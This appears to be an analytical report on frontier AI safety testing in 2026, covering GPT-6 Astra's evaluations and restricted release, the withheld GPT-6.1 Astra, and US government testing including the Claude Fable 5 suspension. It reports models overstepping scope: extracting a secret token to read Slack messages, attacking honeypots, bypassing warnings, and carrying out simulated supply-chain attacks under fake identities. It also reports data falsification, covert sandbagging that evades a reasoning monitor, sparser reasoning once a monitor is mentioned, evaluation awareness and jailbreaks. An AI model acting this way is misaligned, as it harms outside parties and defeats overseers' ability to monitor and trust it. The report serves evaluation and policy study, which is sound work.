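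Several precautions would have helped in these cases. Testers can check for themselves that a test has no route to the internet, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular did adequately. They can tell the model which systems it may attack, and watch the runs live instead of reading transcripts months later. Models also need a safe alternative when a task is impossible, so OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop. Someone also needs the authority to halt a test. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. METR wants independent researchers to lead or at least review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder.

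Some precautions make a test less informative. Leaving on the filters used for customers would hide the model's full skill, and a model given a precise list of permitted targets may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Strict isolation and live monitoring interfere less, because they stop the model only when it goes beyond its target.

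## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one model released, one withheld

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, although the model had reached the most severe cyber level in the company's safety framework. Later that month, the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within limits. But in a simulated hacking exercise run by AISI, it was more than four times as likely as Sol to attack outsiders' software.

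### From "cannot rule out" to a restricted release

After several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

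OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical if it can carry out novel attacks from a broad goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore encrypted saved versions of Astra, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and made new versions pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

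The strongest evidence for the rating came from long attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that staff gave Astra a browser's source code, a goal and up to 64 helper agents, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

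An outside test by the security company Irregular had less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI gave the model more time and help, or because the two companies defined "hardened" differently. OpenAI was right to give more weight to the successes, since a failure in one set-up cannot show that the model lacks a skill it has used in another.

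OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The standard was that they should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves much to judgement.

OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers over the following days. The version for these users would help review and patch code but refused advanced security work. OpenAI initially reserved that work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

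Four private companies tried to get past the safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI added fixes and was still testing them at launch, much as it had been with GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. It runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. The monitor does not cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, and it cannot automatically pause some requests on another.

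### The evidence that Astra behaved better

OpenAI wrote in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better aligned than Sol. It had a good deal of evidence for this. These are some of the results from the system card:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Attacks on decoy systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
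| Attempts to get round a refusal by Codex's automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Obeys improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, when told when to ask for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The second row is the test that OpenAI advertised most. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI staff took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid an extra copy of each answer in the surrounding infrastructure, where a well-behaved model should not look. Stealing this copy, the "honeypot", took real effort but was much easier than solving the task. The models ran without production cyber safeguards. Astra never attacked the honeypots and solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

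OpenAI has published several figures for Sol on this test. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48.2%, the card 55.4% and the post of 1 September 56%. On a slightly updated version later in September, Sol attacked the decoys in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%. The figures may differ partly because some count attempts and others count successes. Astra scored zero every time, so Sol scored higher in each case, but any figure quoted for Sol should be accompanied by the version it comes from.

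OpenAI did not train Astra on honeypots like these, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is therefore some evidence that this training's effect carried over to a new situation. The evidence covers only two kinds of decoy, both in unusually difficult hacking exercises.

The replayed coding tasks covered more ordinary work. In a deployment simulation, OpenAI had both models write the final turn of tasks that its employees had given to Codex. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 meant something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case rated 3, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

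Astra received 34 flags of this severity, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, or about one in 740. If the flags were independent, a gap this large would very rarely occur by chance, and the true reduction is probably between about 30% and 70%. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, but Astra searched for credentials more often.

OpenAI warned that these results are more useful for judging the risk of internal use than for predicting what customers will see. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, goes further and rejects drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from counts of flags on everyday tasks, whether OpenAI or Anthropic does it. The objection is sound if "aligned" means that a model would behave well even when it had a lot to gain from behaving badly, because everyday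 tasks rarely create that situation. But a customer who wants an agent to leave other people's credentials alone still has good reason to care about the counts.

### What the monitor might have missed

OpenAI's count depends on how well the monitor detects misbehaviour, and Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's reasoning is shorter and contains less incriminating information. OpenAI found that even a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse on Astra.

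The possible effect on the comparison is easy to work out. Suppose the monitor catches a share a of Astra's serious misbehaviour and a share b of Sol's. The true numbers are then 34 ÷ a and 73 ÷ b, which are equal when

a ÷ b = 34 ÷ 73 ≈ 0.47

The improvement would be entirely illusory only if the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for serious acts such as deleting cloud storage, which the monitor can detect from the model's actions, whatever the model writes. But if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, the true reduction would be 38% instead of the measured 53%.

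Other tests measured how much control Astra has over its written reasoning. When OpenAI gave models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. In one example, researchers asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still gave the right answer.

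AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. The more a model can do without writing its reasoning, the less a monitor has to read. Using a time horizon like METR's, AISI estimated that Astra could solve problems that take people 30.9 minutes, and Sol problems that take 3.6 minutes. It warned that the problems might have appeared in Astra's training data.

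This matters for capability tests too. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that checked Astra's reasoning specifically for sandbagging detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with almost all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

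The model did this because OpenAI asked it to, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the long reasoning that a complicated plan requires. But when OpenAI told Astra to attack a honeypot and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model wrote much less of it, and sometimes none, even though OpenAI had not told it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see its actions still caught every attack.

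OpenAI argued that Astra's good results on alignment tests made it confident enough to release the model despite the decline in monitoring, but the same decline makes those results harder to trust. Apollo Research, which had three days with a near-final version, was more cautious. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

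### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack corrupts software to reach the people who rely on it. AISI based its new test on recent cases of AI models doing this to real open-source projects. It gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge and told it that earlier attempts had failed. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Attacking an open-source project might help Astra reach its target, but the project was outside the exercise.

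Other AI models simulated every response, so nobody could get hurt. In these simulations, Astra wrote malicious code and submitted it to outside projects. It also invented identities and made useful contributions to win developers' trust.

The result depended heavily on the wording of the task:

| What the task said about internet access | Runs with this behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 499 | 12% |
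| Explicitly out of bounds | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |

Adding one restriction cut the rate by a factor of 30, which suggests that Astra usually obeys a clear rule but is much less reliable at working out an unstated one. In the runs that AISI examined most closely, the model always considered what was in scope, and often went ahead anyway. It asked the user for permission to take certain actions in 81% of cases. In 27% it proceeded even though it had received only automated replies, some of which it had recognised as automated.

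On launch day these findings were in the system card, a long document that the launch post linked to, but not in the post itself. Most customers will have read only the post. Socket, a security vendor, pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had announced the flattering comparison with Sol and left out the independent results that undercut it. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to state more clearly that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

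UK AISI published its own report on 28 September, and its comparison of Astra with Sol further weakened OpenAI's claim. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figures reflect the model's tendencies rather than what a customer would see. The rise from 12% to 29.2% probably comes from a difference in the scenarios, the model settings or what AISI counted, rather than from Astra getting worse.

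UK AISI's choice to simulate everything was sensible. In July its staff had run an exercise with seven models and 122 runs on networks built to resemble real ones, and some agents had gone beyond the permitted targets. OpenAI reported that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. Simulation removes that danger but makes the result harder to interpret. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, AISI's result is much weaker evidence about how it would treat real systems. But models from other companies, including Claude Mythos 5, have attacked real systems after wrongly deciding they were simulated. AISI was running further experiments to measure how much Astra's suspicions affected its actions.

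### How both rankings can be right

Sol behaved worse than Astra on OpenAI's tests but better on AISI's test. All the figures could be correct.

The honeypot test and AISI's test both involve a hard hacking task and a forbidden shortcut, but the shortcuts differ. Attacking the honeypot, which was inside the test's own infrastructure, resembles the cheating that OpenAI's training penalised. The shortcut in AISI's test involves writing code for an outside project, which resembles ordinary software work until the malicious code is added. Astra may have learned to avoid shortcuts that resemble the penalised cheating without learning a general rule about other people's property.

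Skill probably matters as well, because a supply-chain attack takes many steps and a model can attempt one and fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol completes a fifth of its attempts and Astra nearly all of them. Their rates of completed attacks would be 6% and almost 30%, close to the published figures, even though both models were equally willing to attack. Astra would still be more dangerous. A developer would need to count attempts as well as completed attacks to decide whether better training or tighter containment would help more.

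The tests also cover situations that differ enormously in how often they occur. Replayed coding tasks represent the daily work of OpenAI's staff. AISI's scenario combines a hard task, repeated failure, unexpected internet access and unclear rules, which is rare in most offices. Suppose that a share of all tasks resembles AISI's scenario and the rest resemble the coding tasks. Taking the published rates at face value gives these totals for every 100,000 tasks:

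| Share of tasks like AISI's scenario | Serious acts by Sol | Serious acts by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 141 | 92 |
| 0.3% | 153 | 150 |
| 1% | 196 | 354 |

Astra causes fewer serious acts than Sol if less than about one task in 320 resembles AISI's scenario, and more if the share is higher. The table counts each act equally, but planting malicious code in widely used software is much worse than reading someone's Slack messages. If it is ten times worse, the threshold falls to about one task in 3,200.

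This is only a rough guide, because it treats simulated attacks as real and ignores the safeguards that AISI had switched off, but it shows why "better aligned" is too broad a claim. OpenAI's evidence is relevant and encouraging for a company that uses Astra to update spreadsheets, but AISI's matters more for a security team that leaves Astra working on hard targets overnight.

That security team can also act on AISI's result by writing down what is out of bounds and cutting off access that the task does not need. A written rule alone is not enough. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations after being told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

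Which result matters more also depends on how people use Astra. On 29 September, the day after AISI published its report, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that works unsupervised for days is more likely to hit an obstacle and get around it in an unexpected way than one that answers a single request. OpenAI could replay such long tasks, including ones with ambiguous limits, and publish the results alongside the figures for ordinary coding.

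### The model that OpenAI held back

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

That description fits several of the tests OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, including the honeypot, the access barriers and the office tasks. It does not identify which of them GPT-6.1 failed, or by how much. "Not reliably" could describe a model that oversteps once in a thousand difficult tasks or once in three. GPT-6 Astra was not perfectly reliable either. It bypassed 19% of the warnings in one test, and OpenAI released it knowing that AISI had seen it attack outside projects in 12% of simulated runs.

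Outsiders would need results for both models on the same tests to tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to each. Much worse results for GPT-6.1 would mean the company followed a consistent rule. If the results were about as good, OpenAI had become stricter within a month, perhaps because of what it had learned since the first release. Worse results and a stricter standard could each be a good reason to withhold the model, but they would lead to different predictions about the next one.

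OpenAI itself decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable in June. For GPT-6 Astra, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership made the decision, and the same people probably decided on GPT-6.1. Developers had rarely changed a release because of an alignment test before this. Anthropic, for example, limited Claude Mythos Preview mostly because of its hacking skills.

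OpenAI's staff could still use GPT-6.1 for research or as a coding agent after the company shelved its release, and the July break-in showed that a model that exceeds its authority can do harm in internal use too. The monitoring and alignment tests that OpenAI had introduced for internal use of GPT-6 Astra offer some protection, because they apply to Astra-based models generally. If GPT-6.1 failed those alignment tests, OpenAI's rules would have kept it from most employees as well as from the public. If it failed only a later test, some staff may already have been using it.

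OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of 2026, so the faults in GPT-6.1 delayed the series by at most about three months from the planned October date.

OpenAI lost any extra sales a better model would have brought during the delay, along with any training work it could not reuse. Customers went without the improvement in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout, so OpenAI did not lose all the income from a leading model. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra therefore cost far less than withholding GPT-6 Astra would have if Sol had been the only other model OpenAI could sell.

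### What the two decisions reveal about commercial pressure

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep releasing models. In August, both it and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had just paused some work on its models, while Anthropic said its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Axios noted that these different approaches to safety might put the companies on different release schedules. At the end of September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

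A company that cared only about looking successful to investors would probably not have abandoned a launch that week. The shelving is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine whether a model is released, but it is not good evidence that the pressure has no effect. The delay may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests, because investors might welcome it if they fear another incident like the one in July, which could cost the company far more than a few months of extra sales would bring in.

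The release of GPT-6 Astra is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI released the model 27 days after first saying it might be Critical, which is quick for a system that can break into a hardened browser. But the company used those days to add safeguards, and it kept the strongest cyber functions from most customers. A careful company with no rivals might have done the same, or it might have waited for AISI's follow-up.

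A consistent company could have released one model and withheld the other even if both carried the same risk. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a flaw that would cause a loss of 1,000, in the invented units of the earlier calculation. The expected loss from releasing either model is then 50. If releasing GPT-6 Astra is worth 100 because it is far better than anything else the company sells, the company gains 50 on balance by releasing it. If releasing GPT-6.1 Astra is worth only 30 because it is a modest improvement on GPT-6 Astra, withholding it is better by 20.

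Commercial pressure would be easier to see if OpenAI had to withhold a model far better than anything it already sold while a competitor was about to launch a similar one.

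## Government testing before release, from agreements to law

OpenAI itself decided to release GPT-6 Astra and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. No US federal law required a government test of either model, and the government's testers depend on voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026, however, the government used powers meant for controlling exports to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch.

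### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI, the US testing body, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024 and had renegotiated their terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article counted these five companies as every major frontier laboratory in the country, although they did not include Meta.

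The agreements give CAISI access to models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and can work in classified environments, which presumably lets them use secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that they could not show to a company. CAISI concentrates on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

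NIST gave that total but did not say what the evaluations found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often CAISI has found a serious problem, or how often a developer has changed a model because of one.

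NIST described the agreements as a way to inform the government and encourage voluntary improvements, and mentioned no power to stop a release. CAISI's work is therefore valuable only to the extent that developers respond to it or agencies use it to prepare their own defences.

An administration can also reshape CAISI easily, because no statute gives it permanent standing. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, held the job for four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

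### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3, on testing, gave agencies 60 days to set up a system.

| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 3(a) | Agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models" |
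| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners |
| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government together choose the partners that get early access |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model |

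The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be weeks before any public release. Claude Mythos Preview went to partners on 7 April. If the framework had existed then, the government could have received the model on 8 March at the earliest. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using it for 12 days. The framework therefore does little about harm a model can do inside the company.

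The order is also narrow. Only hacking ability makes a model "covered", so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that often exceeds its instructions, would not qualify unless it was also strong at hacking. CAISI's separate agreements cover biological and chemical risks, but the order gives the NSA the decisive judgement on hacking and NIST only a consulting role.

The order also addresses the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Project Glasswing exposed. Section 2(d) tells the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches come first. Section 2(c) asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A limited release tends to leave small organizations like these waiting for access.

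Officials finished the testing framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests assess only hacking ability, and developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that a voluntary scheme could miss risks if developers stayed out, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. It added that storing sensitive details about many models on federal systems would make those systems a target.

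The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA's director both help set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake. There is also no public definition of a covered model, and there are no published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. The lack of criteria matters commercially because trusted partners get a powerful model before their competitors do.

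Some secrecy is reasonable, because published test questions end up in training data and a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. But the NSA could keep the questions secret and still publish a general definition, the number of models tested and an estimate of how often the tests are wrong.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models while officials keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not rely on money from developers. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so the proposal would protect the assessment from developers' influence better than from the NSA's.

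### Why the government pulled Claude Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. On 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got round some of Fable's protections, according to *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a Financial Express article that collects accounts from several American outlets. Politico's source said that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion.

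The two sides describe the next day differently. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to remove it and received no prior notice of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials set the 90-minute deadline after a long discussion.

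At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said the evidence it had seen showed a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, already known flaws in a piece of software. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

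Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique therefore exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. If so, the technique gave an attacker nothing new. The comparison is useful, but Anthropic ran it while its own product was under suspicion. It also doesn't show whether someone could have extended the technique to harder targets, where Fable 5 would outdo the weaker models.

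The government published much less. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concern (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By that account, officials were judging the company's conduct as well as its model. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the same jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic replied that officials had never raised it.

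Under Secretary Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that issued the order, later told lawmakers that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. He denied that it was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

This answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce either overrode its own testers or acted on other grounds if CAISI already held that view on 12 June. If CAISI reached it only afterwards, Commerce acted before the most relevant test was complete. Publishing CAISI's findings, with dates, would show when it reached that view.

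### The legal power behind the order

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence to export a particular item. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of such controls on a particular frontier model.

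*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence for specific exports.

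The second fits the order badly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that it concerns military intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also identifies a plausible defence for Anthropic in an exception for widely distributed software. The interim controls look like a stronger legal basis, but Anthropic complied, so no judge had to rule on the order.

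Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any compulsory licence for AI models. The two do not strictly conflict, because clause 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Clause 3(c) therefore did not guarantee that developers could release models freely.

### How the suspension ended

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in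 exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did. If the technique was harmless, the main technical effect of the episode was to make the model slightly less useful for legitimate programming.

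Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work alongside the testers, provide computing power for their research, and share new safeguards for them to test independently.

### Whether earlier testing could have prevented it

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

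More hours might have uncovered Amazon's technique, but others would probably have remained. Suppose a model has 20 narrow jailbreaks, and testers have a 90% chance of finding each one before launch, independently of the rest. The chance that they find all 20 is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

If a model had 20 narrow jailbreaks and testers had a 99% chance of finding each one, they would still miss at least one about 18% of the time. If any narrow jailbreak is enough reason to withdraw a model, a developer can test for months and still have to withdraw it in the first week after release. Anthropic argued that this standard would halt nearly all frontier releases.

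Testing before the launch could have helped if the government and Anthropic had agreed what to do about the results. They needed a way to grade a jailbreak, a deadline for investigating it, and an official with clear authority to decide. Anthropic has since begun drafting a grading scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
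- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find the technique

Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion. This could be checked by giving the same task to a few weaker models, which seems feasible within a day or two. Officials could have asked for that test before withdrawing the model, perhaps while Anthropic temporarily blocked the technique. But a developer should not be the only judge of jailbreaks of its own models, and the companies drafting the scheme all have products or partnerships at stake.

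The August framework would not have settled the dispute by itself. Clause 3(a) covers measuring how well a model can hack, but the dispute was over whether the safeguards held. Nobody doubted that the model underlying Fable 5 was very good at hacking. Anthropic has promised to submit its safeguards for testing, which comes closer to what was missing in June, but the promise does not bind other companies.

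Any test that led to a refusal before the launch would at least have spared customers disruption. Some companies built Fable 5 into their products during its three days on sale, and the National Law Review advised them to search their systems for any tool that still sent it requests.

### American testers first

In September 2026 the White House asked developers to give new models to American testers before giving them to Britain's AISI. Like CAISI, AISI depends on developers' cooperation, and companies based in the United States have more to fear from the US government than from the British government.

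Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI, possibly because of the request, a crowded schedule, or its efforts to repair relations with the government after June.

Being second in the queue can amount to being left out. If American testers use their full 30 days and the developer is unwilling to wait longer, AISI has to test the model after release. Losing a second tester matters because each misses different things. If two testers each catch 60% of serious flaws independently, together they catch

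1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

In practice the gain is smaller, since testers use similar methods and tend to miss the same flaws. But AISI has found problems that developers probably would not have publicized, including the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, and it published results on both models. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so if it replaced AISI's work, the public would learn less even if the tests were equally good.

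### What binding law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty to test. The duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

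California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. The developer chooses the tests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes a bargain in which the state lets companies design their own methods, because they hold most of the expertise, in return for evidence that officials can check.

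New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow similar designs. In its final form, the New York law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. These are the main requirements of the European, Californian and New York laws:

| Law | Testing | Publication | Outside audit | Approval before release | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, including adversarial tests | Test records go mainly to the regulator | No general duty; the code of practice calls for outside assessment in some cases | No | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
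| California, SB 53 | As set out in the developer's own framework | Framework and a report on each new model | No, but developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As set out in the developer's own framework | Framework and reports on models | No | No | 1 January 2027 |

None of the three requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission can require fixes and, if necessary, restrict or recall a model that breaks the rules, but it generally acts after the model reaches the market. California can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. The law's effect will therefore depend mainly on whether customers, journalists and officials use what developers disclose.

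A law like California's would have changed little in the cases described in this report. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish system cards, and critics often complain that a card does not support its conclusion. But a legal duty to publish makes it harder for a company to stop publishing when a result is embarrassing. The law also makes a false statement about catastrophic risk a legal matter.

### Whether release should need approval

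The options before Congress include a bill that would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment and a discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models. Neither had become law by July, when the Congressional Research Service wrote about them.

Supporters of mandatory approval can point to Fable 5, which showed that the government will block a model if it is worried enough, even when the law doesn't require approval. Without such a law, the refusal came with no published standard, hearing or deadline. Writing the power into law would restrain officials as well as companies. Anthropic supported this even on the day of its suspension, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. A binding rule would also cover the developer that most needs testing, which may be the most likely to decline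 a voluntary test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* predicts that interventions like the one in June will become more frequent as models grow more powerful. Each will be less disruptive if everyone knows the rules in advance.

Opponents can cite the same episode, in which officials took a popular product away from its users over a finding that, on the published evidence, weaker models could reproduce. An agency with a permanent veto would have the same reason to be too cautious, because people would blame it for a disaster it allowed but seldom for a benefit it delayed. It could also use the veto to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic was fighting the administration in two lawsuits at the time of the May agreements, after the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. There is no evidence that this dispute caused the June order, but when officials give few reasons, neither the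 company nor the public can rule it out.

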